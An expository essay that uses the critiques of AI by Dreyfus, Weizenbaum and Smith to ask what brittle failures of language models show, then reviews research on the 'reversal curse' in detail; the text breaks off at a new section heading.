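# Brittle failures of language models as evidence of competence without judgment

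## What the critics of calculation said, and what a failure can show

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Such models now solve problems in mathematics and programming that most specialists cannot, yet some have failed at questions that look trivial by comparison. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is usually called brittleness, meaning a large loss of accuracy after a change that should not matter to someone who understands the task.

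People disagree about what a failure of this kind reveals, and the disagreement is much older than language models. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that reason is nothing but reckoning. Gottfried Leibniz hoped for a symbolic language that would let anyone who doubted a result settle the matter by calculating. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) presented artificial intelligence as a continuation of that hope and argued that the hope would be disappointed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, and Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher, also held that calculation, however powerful, is not judgment. Judgment here means deliberation that fits the actual situation and responds to what is at stake in it. The three critics differ over what calculation leaves out, so they would expect different things of a machine's mistakes.

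### Dreyfus on relevance

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was writing about programs that applied explicit rules to stored facts. These programs were based on a theory by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. As Hubert and his brother Stuart Dreyfus later summarised it, a brain and a suitably programmed computer both produce intelligent behaviour by manipulating symbols according to formal rules. Hubert objected that a rule is useless until something has picked out the facts it applies to.

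In Dreyfus's example, what a knife means in a scene depends on whether the scene is a kitchen, an operating theatre or a fight, so a program needs a rule for telling these contexts apart. But it can recognise a context only by its features, and which features count depends on some wider context, which the program must also recognise by rule. This regress would stop if certain signs always meant the same thing, as they can for some animals. In stickleback fish, for example, a fixed visual signal sets off courtship. Dreyfus could find no such signs in human life. A programmer might write out a hierarchy of contexts by hand, but would have to spell out everything that people take for granted, because almost any fact can become important in some situation.

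On this account, people avoid the regress because they never begin with neutral facts. They are already in a situation, carried over from the moment before, and their bodies and needs already determine what matters in it. Situated understanding, as the term is used below, means a grasp of what matters in a particular situation, including which unstated things are relevant and which stated things are not. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, described how learners acquire it by starting with rules and becoming more skilled as they leave them behind. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reads 10, while a more advanced one changes when the engine sounds strained. A novice chess player trades pieces whenever the count of their values is favourable, and later learns to avoid a cramped pawn structure, which is harder to define and has exceptions.

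From this Dreyfus derived a forecast. The 1972 book sorts intelligent activity into four areas and gives the prospects of programming each.

| Area | Role of the situation | Examples | Prospect for programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Irrelevant | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Good |
| II. Simple formal | None; all meanings are explicit | Noughts and crosses, mechanical proofs | Good |
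| III. Complex formal | None from outside, but too many possibilities to count out | Chess, go, harder proofs | Partial |
| IV. Nonformal | Essential and not explicit | Riddles, translating in context, open-ended problems | None |

The important boundary is between areas III and IV. Dreyfus insisted that everyday understanding is different in kind from chess rather than more complicated, and that it is more primitive, because people have it before they have mathematics. This explains the irony he noted in his chapter *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, that computers had done best at the "higher" rational functions once thought uniquely human and worst at the "lower" ones. A single exercise can also involve both sides of the boundary. In a school word problem, doing the sum belongs to area II, while seeing which numbers are relevant to the question belongs to area IV.

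Dreyfus is thus the only one of the three whose theory centres on brittleness. His theory predicts that programs will do well when someone else has determined what is relevant, and will fail, perhaps absurdly, when they have to determine it themselves. It also predicts that storing more facts will not help, because the program must then determine whether each new fact is relevant.

Some of the forecast was wrong. As evidence of trouble, Dreyfus cited the failure of programs to become chess champions, prove any interesting theorem or translate languages. Programs have since done all three, and translation in context was an area IV task. How much this damages the theory depends on its target. Dreyfus says in the book that he is arguing only against programming a computer with a fully formed adult intelligence. He left open, with evident doubt, whether a "child computer" could begin with simple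 responses and learn its way up. He and his brother later observed that the builder of a neural network supplies a history of training inputs and the network adjusts its own parameters, with no rules drawn from a theory of the domain. The regress of rules does not obviously apply to such a machine. In the 1992 edition, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus raised a different worry: a network might generalise from its examples in ways no person would, unless it shared some human needs and something of the human body.

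Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, had a more basic complaint. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he accused Dreyfus of treating an inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none exists. The charge is fair against anyone who infers a permanent limit from a present failure. Dreyfus also gave a reason in principle, the regress, but it applies to systems that must identify contexts by explicit rule.

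### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum became a critic through his own program, ELIZA, which he published at MIT in 1966. ELIZA held typed conversations, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how it worked. The program scanned a sentence from left to right, looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords, and turned the sentence into a reply using a rule attached to the keyword. Some keywords took priority over others. "Everybody" outranked "I", so ELIZA could answer a complaint about everybody with "Who in particular are you thinking of". It had no information about the people the user had in mind or about anything else.

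ELIZA is a plain case of pattern matching, which means producing an answer because the input resembles earlier examples, without tracking the structure that makes the answer correct. Its patterns came from its programmer, whereas a language model gets them from training. Users still credited ELIZA with understanding. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* retells how Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA, soon asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum concluded that fluent conversation is poor evidence of a mind, and he was alarmed at how readily people took it for good evidence.

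Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes between deciding and choosing, which a Social Science Research Council summary presents as the book's central distinction. Deciding is a computation that can eventually be programmed, while choosing is a product of judgment, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotion. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum denied that "judgment" was the right word for a verdict reached by logic alone, since such a process could have only one outcome. Present-day language models usually generate words partly at random, so their outcomes are not fixed. That would hardly have changed Weizenbaum's mind, because elsewhere in the book he compared judicial decisions by computer to a sophisticated way of flipping coins.

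Weizenbaum thought that only humans ought to attempt certain acts of thought, however intelligent machines become, in a passage quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025). John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, read Weizenbaum's book as a claim that computers will not be clever enough. Weizenbaum corrected him in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, and thought it wrong to argue that something is impossible because we don't yet know how to do it. He did hold that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence would always be alien to some range of human affairs. The book's main point, so far as it had a single one, was that no one way of seeing the world, including the computer metaphor,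 is enough to understand it. Weizenbaum agreed with McCarthy, though, that another main point was about which tasks to hand over to computers.

Weizenbaum's objection depends little on machines making errors, as his exchange with McCarthy over psychotherapy shows. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with treatment by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost in the process. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. In the book, he makes the same argument about courts and clinics, where a computer might reach correct decisions in some cases, but on grounds that "no human being should be willing to accept".

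So Weizenbaum's case does not depend on whether machines fail. The remark about alien intelligence comes closest to a prediction. If it is right, a machine's mistakes in human affairs should look different from people's, whether or not there are more of them.

### Smith on reckoning and judgment

When Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2019, neural networks had already replaced hand-written rules in much of the field. Smith saw this as real progress, because the older programs were built on the assumption of a world of neat objects with definite properties, while networks work on a mass of fine detail and weak correlations, which is closer to how the world is. He still held that no approach then available, including deep learning, would lead to genuine intelligence.

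Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculative skill, which a machine can have without caring about, or being committed to, what it calculates about. Judgment, in the definition that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), is "a form of dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and is appropriate to the situation. "Dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded, not indifferent. Smith called judgment the standard to which human thinking should aspire, so people can fall short of it.

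Smith's argument for why caring matters begins with representation. A computer's internal states may describe the world correctly or incorrectly, but it is usually the computer's users who notice the difference and care about it. For the states to be about the world for the machine itself, the machine would have to treat the world as the authority wherever the two disagree, which Smith called deferring. To defer, a system must be able to tell how things are from how it represents them. It must also be bound by what it finds, which for Smith means that the difference between getting the world right and getting it wrong has to matter to the system. Otherwise, the system has no reason of its own to correct an error.

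*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) reproduces an example in which someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive, just after a trickster has swapped the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. A person could fall for the same trick, but Smith's complaint is that the computer cannot distinguish a particular stick from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive", so nothing would make the copy a mistake from its own point of view.

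Smith thought reckoning systems astonishingly powerful in some respects and spectacularly deficient in others, so uneven performance would not have surprised him. His theory might lead one to look for errors where a description does not match the thing described. But under the theory, a system could answer every question on a test correctly and still be reckoning, because it would lack a relation to the world, which a test score does not measure directly. Keer, who is sympathetic, found it hard to tell where the book sketches a specific mechanism and where it offers a placeholder for a future theory. That makes it difficult to say what observation would count against Smith's theory.

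Mitchell's argument is more directly about brittleness. In her view, language models are built on the achievements of human intelligence, since they receive the world already divided into objects and described in words, and they have no self for which anything is at stake. However much data developers train them on, a category of "everything else" remains, and she holds that AI cannot yet deal with it reliably. Because this is a claim about performance, experiments can test it more easily than they can test whether a machine cares.

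Smith said he feared that people would rely on reckoning in situations that call for judgment, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would expect human thinking to resemble it. Dreyfus had ended a chapter in 1972 with a similar warning about "subintelligent human beings".

### How a language model produces an answer

All three books predate ChatGPT, and whether their arguments reach such systems depends partly on how the systems work.

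A developer first cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A neural network then reads the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The network is a long chain of arithmetic operations containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error at that point is −log *p*: about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training changes all the weights by small steps in the direction that reduces the total error,

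L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for the weights. Developers then train the network further, on sample conversations, on ratings of its answers, and on problems whose answers a computer can check.

This formula has no term for truth or relevance. It rewards whatever makes the next token easier to predict. There is often more than one way to predict well, so the formula alone does not show that the resulting network only matches patterns. A network can complete "17 + 25 =" because that sum appeared many times in its training text, or because training produced a mechanism inside it that adds. Both give the same answers on familiar sums, but their answers differ on inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data in some stated respect, such as length or format. Researchers therefore test models with perturbations,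 which are controlled changes to a problem, such as new names or an added clause, to see whether the answer changes as it should.

A language model can draw the information in an answer from its weights or from its context. Training spreads information across a great many numbers in the weights, where nobody can simply look it up. The context is the text the model is currently reading, including the user's question and everything the model has written so far. A model may have no trouble using a fact from a document in its context and still fail to produce the same fact from its weights, so "the model has this information" can mean two different things.

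Thinking, in the technical sense, is intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. Models trained to do this are called reasoning models, and developers train them largely by rewarding thinking that ends in a correct answer. The network performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer at once has only a few steps to work with. If it writes out intermediate results first, they become part of the context and later steps can build on them, much as a person uses scrap paper. The same model can therefore fail a question that it would pass if allowed to think first, so a report of a failure means little unless it specifies whether the experimenters allowed thinking.

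### Competence, comprehension and performance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of skill "competence without comprehension." A pocket calculator adds correctly with no idea of what a number is, and termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound. The phrase could almost define reckoning, but Dennett drew a different conclusion from Smith's. He thought that comprehension is built from many such competences and comes in degrees. If so, there may be no single point at which a machine passes from calculating to understanding, and whether it understands may be too coarse a question.

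Linguists use "competence" in a different sense. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished between a speaker's knowledge of a language and their use of it on a given occasion. Most English speakers get lost in "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", although they know every construction in it. They can work it out with a pencil and some patience (the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, the rat died), because the difficulty comes from limited memory rather than a gap in their grammar. From here on, except in Dennett's phrase, competence means what a system is able to do, and performance means what it does on a given occasion under given conditions.

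Experiments observe performance, so anyone who draws a conclusion about competence has to argue for it. Defenders of machines can abuse the distinction by excusing any failure as a slip of performance, so the excuse needs independent support. It has such support in the case of the rat sentence, because the difficulty disappears when the reader gets pencil and paper, which supply no grammar. A comparable defence of a language model would have to name the condition that interfered and show that the failure goes away when the experimenter removes that condition without hinting at the answer.

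### From a failure to a lack of understanding

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to write out the argument that people often have in mind when they point to a brittle failure:

1. A system that understood this task would not fail on this version of it.
2. This system fails on this version.
3. So this system does not understand the task.
4. So its successes on other versions are pattern matching.

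The first premise is a claim about what understanding guarantees. People who understand arithmetic still make slips, especially when they are tired, hurried or misled by the wording. If Dennett is right that understanding comes in degrees, a system might also understand a task well enough for most versions and not for this one. Much depends on whether the change from the ordinary version should matter. Changing a name in an arithmetic problem should make no difference, but a puzzle with twice as many steps is harder, and anyone would be likely to lose some accuracy on it.

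The second premise can be wrong in several ways, even though it looks like a simple report. The question may be ambiguous, or the official answer mistaken. The model may not have had room to write out its answer in full. Its output is partly random, so it may have failed once but would succeed on nine further attempts. "This system" also needs a name and a date, because a result for a 2023 model may not hold for its successors, or for the same model with thinking switched on.

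Step 3 follows from the two premises, provided that "the task" means the same thing throughout. In practice, its meaning tends to broaden. A model fails on a word problem with an irrelevant clause, and people conclude that it does not understand arithmetic, or mathematics, or anything. A narrower conclusion might be that it is bad at ignoring irrelevant clauses. Dreyfus would consider that a serious defect, but it is not the same as being unable to add.

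The last step leaves out the possibilities between understanding and matching patterns. A network might carry out a correct procedure that works only up to a certain length, or apply the right method to the wrong numbers. Its successes would then be partly due to the structure of the problem, even though its failures are real. The step can also mislead in the other direction. If a developer trains the next model on the question that the last one failed, the failure will disappear, but nobody will have learned whether the new model understands.

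In a more modest, non-deductive version of the argument, a failure is only evidence, and its strength depends on how much more likely the failure is if the system matches patterns than if it understands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern matcher would fail a certain altered question 60 percent of the time and someone who understood it 5 percent of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds in favour of pattern matching by twelve. If people who plainly understand the question fail it 30 percent of the time, the same failure only doubles the odds. Dreyfus's own reasoning is closer to this version, since he starts from a theory of how people cope with situations, predicts where programs will fail, and counts the failures as support.

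## Facts learned in one direction: the reversal curse

The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the study that gave this failure its name. It found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not name A when asked about B. Someone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can normally also answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", although people also recite most memorised sequences more easily forwards than backwards.

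The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named the parent 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 the parent from each pair and asked for a child. It succeeded for 33 percent of the pairs, although it had ten attempts at each and needed only one correct answer. GPT-4 had already stated every one of these facts in the other direction.

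This result is suggestive but has two weaknesses. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's training text, so outsiders cannot check how often Pfeiffer's name comes before Cruise's. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower its score on questions about little-known parents. Berglund and colleagues addressed this second problem by testing Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child. To address the first problem, they needed facts whose order they could control.

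### The test on invented people

The researchers therefore made people up. GPT-4 wrote names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and the researchers paired them at random. For 30 of these people the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. The researchers then finetuned GPT-3, which means they trained the finished model further on this small set of sentences. Afterward they asked it questions in wordings it had not seen.

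The largest version, GPT-3-175B, did well when the question followed the order of the training sentences. It produced the right name for 96.7 percent of descriptions in the description-first group, and the right description for 50.0 percent of names in the name-first group. The second figure is lower partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.1 percent for the description-first group and 0.0 percent for the name-first group.

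A model that scores zero could still have learned something, because the right name might have become more likely without becoming the most likely. To check, the researchers compared the probability the model gave to the right name with the probability it gave to a random name from the same set. In one run of GPT-3-175B, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one, which put the random name very slightly ahead. None of their twelve comparisons, across four model sizes, showed a significant difference, so learning the fact in one direction did not measurably help the model with the other.

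"The Reversal Curse" also describes several attempts to fix the failure. The researchers added a third group of people whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn to reverse facts. They also enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents, varied the training settings, switched to a Llama model and rewrote the facts as instructions for answering questions. None of these changes helped, but the researchers acknowledged that this doesn't prove the failure can't be fixed, since a setting they did not try might have worked.

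GPT-3 models that could not reverse "A is B" when they had learned it in training did so almost perfectly when the sentence was in the prompt. The smallest version, with 350 million parameters, scored 100 percent in one direction and 96.67 percent in the other, and the larger versions made no errors.

These models could work out that B is A from the statement that A is B, but they could not recall a stored fact starting from its second half. A person who understands and remembers a sentence can usually do both, so it is easy to mistake this failure of recall for a failure of inference.

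### How training leaves the other direction empty

The cause is easiest to see in a language of four words: Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan. Suppose a simple model is a table that lists, for each word, a score for every word that might come next. The model turns those scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. All the scores start at zero, so every next word has a probability of 0.25. The whole training text is "Alice Bob", where Bob is the answer to a question about Alice.

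1. The model reads "Alice" and uses the scores under Alice to predict the next word. It gives Bob 0.25.
2. Training raises Bob's score under Alice in proportion to the shortfall, 1 − 0.25, and lowers each of the other three scores under Alice in proportion to its probability, 0.25.
3. With a step size of 1, Bob's score becomes 0.75 and the others become −0.25. Bob's probability after Alice is now about 0.48. After a second step it is about 0.65, and with more steps it approaches 1.
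4. The scores under Bob stay where they were. The model never had to predict a word that follows Bob, so those scores had no effect on its error, and training had no reason to change them.

If someone now gives the model "Bob" and waits for the next word, Alice has a probability of 0.25, exactly the same as Carol. More training on "Alice Bob" will never change this. In symbols, let Y(next, current) be a score in the table and L the error on this text. For any word C other than Bob,

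∂L/∂Y(Bob, Alice) = −(1 − p(Bob)),  ∂L/∂Y(C, Alice) = p(C),

while ∂L/∂Y(w, Bob) = 0 for every word w. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, proved the general result for a vocabulary of any size: the probability in the trained direction goes to 1, and the probability in reverse stays at chance.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) proves a similar theorem for facts that state a relation, using a small transformer instead of a table. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The one in the paper has a single layer and learns facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" for a number of couples. It has "wife" built in as the exact opposite of "husband", on the assumption that a real model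 would have learned this from earlier text. Even so, after training on the husbands alone, the model asked for Bob's wife gives Alice the same score as every other wife in the set. An earlier analysis, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024), also traced the failure to weights that training strengthens in only one direction.

These theorems cover tiny models under simplifying assumptions, such as attention fixed in advance, so they do not prove that a large model must fail. But experiments on larger models are consistent with them. Jeon and colleagues finetuned several models, including Qwen-3.5 4B, a recent model designed for reasoning, on facts stated in one order. Qwen scored between 81 and 100 percent in the trained order and between 0 and 3 percent in reverse. Its answers were limited to 32 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning.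 Under those conditions, it was no better at reversing newly learned facts than the much older GPT-3 had been.

The mechanism also makes the failure seem less strange. This kind of training makes one continuation more likely after one beginning, and nothing in it amounts to understanding what a sentence states and storing it. Berglund and colleagues had sketched the same idea in 2023, calling each update "myopic" because it depends only on predicting B from A, not on having to predict A from B later.

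### Reversals that would be wrong

One reason developers don't simply strengthen both directions at once is that swapping A and B often produces a false statement or a different one. Swapping the terms in "every dog is a mammal" gives "every mammal is a dog", which is false. "Alice's husband is Bob" does imply something about Bob, but stating it requires replacing "husband" with "wife". If Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, then Cruise is her child, but perhaps not her only one, which is why Berglund and colleagues asked for any child and repeated each question ten times.

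Jeon and colleagues point out that "A is B" and "B is A" are only shorthand. A model should learn the inverse relation where one exists, and it has to work out from its training text which relations have inverses and what they are called. A model that strengthened every association in both directions would make a new and arguably worse kind of mistake.

This is a fair reason not to call the reversal curse a simple failure of logic. It does not apply to the result on invented people, because each description was meant to fit exactly one person, which made the reversal valid. The failure can also be described without mentioning logic. People who write "A is B" quite often go on to write "B is A" in some form, so a good predictor of text should assign the second sentence a slightly higher probability after training on the first. Berglund and colleagues looked for this increase and could not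 detect it.

### Stored facts that a question does not reach

By 2026, researchers could ask how much of this remained in much larger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 Wikipedia facts and ran it on 13 models. The test is meant to show whether a model answers wrongly because the fact is missing from its weights or because the question fails to bring out a fact that is there.

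To test whether a model has *encoded* a fact, the researchers give it the Wikipedia article up to the point where the fact is completed, and have it either finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The fact counts as encoded if the model is right in more than half of eight attempts, without thinking. To test *recall*, they ask about the fact without providing the article. The answer to a direct question is what comes second in the article, and the answer to a reverse question is what comes first. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is direct and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" is reverse. A model counts as fully recalling the fact only if it passes two wordings of each question.

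OpenAI's GPT-5 had encoded 95.3 percent of the facts. It fully recalled 61.6 percent without thinking and a further 21.5 percent with thinking, which left 12.2 percent encoded but not fully recalled either way. Making models larger mostly helped with encoding. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85 percent in the smallest model to 23 percent in the largest, while the share encoded but not recalled grew to about a third. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from little-visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from popular ones, but it recalled only 63.3 percent of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones.

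The direction of the question also affected recall. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent when asked directly and 74 percent when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models recalled less when asked in reverse. With thinking switched on, GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

Reverse questions were still substantially harder when Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all the facts, encoded or not. They did this because the encoding test and the direct questions have the same answer, so limiting the analysis to encoded facts might have favoured direct questions.

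The 74 percent is weak evidence that the curse has largely lifted, because WikiProfile, unlike the test on invented people, doesn't control the order in which a model learned each fact. The order in one Wikipedia article is a poor guide to the order in the rest of a model's training text, and a web page about the Boardwalk may well mention Oasis second. Large models have probably seen many of these facts in both orders. As Berglund and colleagues had warned, a large and varied training set can hide the curse without removing it. Qwen-3.5's results on newly taught facts suggest that this at least partly explains the 74 percent.

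Calderon and colleagues nevertheless concluded that models store the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. Their definition of encoding cannot settle this, because the test for it runs forwards, from the start of the article to the missing words. A model that had learned to get from Oasis to the Boardwalk, but not from the Boardwalk to Oasis, would pass. They would then count its failure on the reverse question as a failure of recall, even though it had never learned the association in that direction.

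Their main evidence therefore comes from multiple-choice versions of the questions. In that format, the disadvantage for reverse questions disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones. The researchers reasoned that models with no association from the Boardwalk back to Oasis should have struggled with reverse questions in any format.

### What a list of options gives away

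An earlier experiment suggests another explanation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) finetuned six models on the invented people from the 2023 study and tested them with open and multiple-choice questions. The scores for Llama 3 8B are typical. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which had four options, would give a score of about 25 percent.

| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Multiple choice |
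|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Name (reverse) | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Description first | Description (reverse) | 4.9% | 28.1% |

The second row matches what Calderon and colleagues saw. The model almost never produces the name from the description, but it picks the name out of a list quite well, slightly better than it does in the trained direction. The third row is odd because the model produces the name 86 percent of the time when asked openly, but does little better than guessing when the same name is one of four options.

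Lin and colleagues explain both rows by models' tendency to start recall from names. Suppose the question describes a composer and the options include Uriah Hawthorne. A model trained on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of…" can recall the description from the name in the list and match it to the question, so it doesn't need to recall the name from the description. A model trained on the description first hasn't learned to go from the name to the description, so the list doesn't help and seems to interfere with recalling the name from the description. To test this explanation, the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. On these questions the recalled fact began with a name at least 70 percent of the time, and usually far more often. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another name on the list, had composed the symphony in question, and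 then chose Pendleton.

Lin and colleagues took the second row as a sign that models grasp the equivalence of a name and a description. That may be so when both are in context, as the 2023 study had already found. But the experiment suggests that the weights do not store this equivalence, because a single forward association is enough to explain the success. The same explanation fits WikiProfile, where the answer to a reverse question is by definition the item that comes first in the article. When the options include that item, the model can use it as a cue and recall the fact in the forward direction.

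The effect of thinking is better evidence that the model has more than a one-way link, because the experimenter adds nothing to the question. Thinking helps the model much as pencil and paper help a reader with the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found that thinking lets models reach answers to simple factual questions that they otherwise practically never reach, even though these questions require no chain of reasoning. But they found that when a model writes down false facts while thinking, its final answer is more likely to be false.

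Neither study shows how thinking helps with reverse questions in particular, but it may let a model generate possible answers and check them. Asked which band first played at the Boardwalk, a model could list bands from Manchester, recall where each of them started, and notice which one started at the Boardwalk. This would replace one backward step with several forward steps and a comparison in context, all of which models do well. If this is right, thinking should help much less with a question like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", which suggests very few possible answers.

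The benefit may also depend on the model's training. When Calderon and colleagues merely prompted the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the gap between direct and reverse questions did not narrow, and the models' answers became less consistent.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) independently supports the distinction between storage and recall, though it concerns the form of a question and not its direction. The researchers trained one model on facts presented in five forms, such as "The capital of X is Y" and "The capital of X:", and another on the same facts as plain statements only. Both models then learned a new set of facts from identical statements. They retrieved the new facts about equally well from statements, but the first model did much better when asked in the other forms, because it had learned how to retrieve facts that way before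 it learned the new ones. So a model can have a fact in its weights and lack a general skill for retrieving it, which is what Calderon and colleagues believe happens with reverse questions.

### One fact or two associations

A model might store the marriage of Alice and Bob as a single record, which it would use to answer questions about either of them. It might instead store two associations, one from Alice to Bob and one from Bob to Alice, in which case it could have one without the other. Behaviour alone may not show which kind of storage a model uses, because a model with both associations answers every question just as a model with a single record would. Models that no longer show the reversal curse are therefore good candidates for studying how such facts are stored internally.

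Several training methods reduce the reversal curse. The crudest is to add reversed sentences to the training text, which teaches the model the second direction. Others change what the model has to predict. In masked training, the model fills in words blanked out anywhere in a sentence, so from "____'s husband is Bob" it must produce "Alice". Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order, are trained this way throughout. When Jeon and colleagues taught one of them, LLaDA-8B, facts that ran from parent to child, it answered 48.3 percent of the reverse questions correctly, compared with 3.0 percent for Qwen-3.5 4B.

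Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what such a cure does inside a model. They applied one version of masked training to BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, and another to Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right like most language models. The training data stated many facts in both directions and others in only one, and the researchers tested the models on the second group. Ordinary training gave reverse scores near zero. On invented celebrities, masked training raised them to 86.4 percent for BERT and 45.0 percent for Gemma.

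The researchers then repeated the training but never blanked out the first entity, so the models never had to predict Alice from Bob. Reverse accuracy fell to 0 percent on all three datasets where they could run this version. The original method apparently works by giving the model practice in the missing direction, and does not seem to teach it to reverse facts in general.

Coda-Forno and colleagues next looked at the network's internal activity while it answered. If the network stored both directions as one record, the activity for "Alice's husband is Bob" should resemble the activity for "Bob's wife is Alice" more than it resembles the activity for unrelated facts. The two were not especially similar in either model. They might still have been connected by a consistent shift, as if the network applied the same "reverse this" operation to every fact. To test this, the researchers trained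 a simple classifier on the differences in activity between pairs of facts, to distinguish pairs made of a fact and its reverse from pairs made of a fact and some other fact. For Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts, and for BERT it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same entity. They concluded that the models probably store each direction as a separate entry.

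But their classifier could only detect linear patterns, meaning shifts that amount to adding roughly the same set of numbers each time. The researchers acknowledge that a network could link the two directions by a more complicated rule that the classifier would miss. The comparison of activity also averaged over just 20 facts, and the models were much smaller than GPT-5. The results are therefore decent evidence about small finetuned models but only weak evidence about the largest ones.

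Two other results suggest that models store the two directions of a fact separately because of how they currently learn, not because transformers must. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained ordinary transformers on facts in which each person or relation was a single symbol. The training data gave some facts in both directions and others in only one. The models learned to reverse the one-directional facts well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. Reversal becomes difficult again when names consist of several tokens, as people's names do. Wang and Sun suggest that the network then represents a person one way when it reads the name and another way when it is about to write it, without connecting the two. They also argue that learning about one person interferes with learning about others whose names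 overlap.

Ma and colleagues proposed a fix that fits this account. They added sentences that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and a finetuned one-billion-parameter Llama model went from answering almost no reverse questions correctly to answering about 50 percent. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent with one-token names but only 10 percent with three-token names. The added sentence also makes the model produce "Alice" after "Alice's husband", which refers to Bob, so it may supply some of the training in the reverse direction that Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. Some remaining errors came from a shortcut in which the model answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

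The results of Calderon and Coda-Forno conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns what models can answer and the other how they store it. A model can store only one-way associations in its weights and still answer most reverse questions, either because its training text also supplied the reverse association or because thinking lets it compensate for the missing one. On present evidence, this describes models better than the view that they store a single fact but can't retrieve it from the other direction. Calderon's multiple-choice result would have been the strongest evidence for that view, but Lin's experiment shows that a forward association can produce the same result.

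Researchers can change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question, such as who Alice's husband is. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), such an edit can succeed in the forward direction and leave the reverse answer as it was. The edited model would then output Carl when asked for Alice's husband, but still output Alice when asked for Bob's wife. This also suggests that the model has no single record of the marriage, since an edit to that record would have changed both answers.

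## School mathematics with changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

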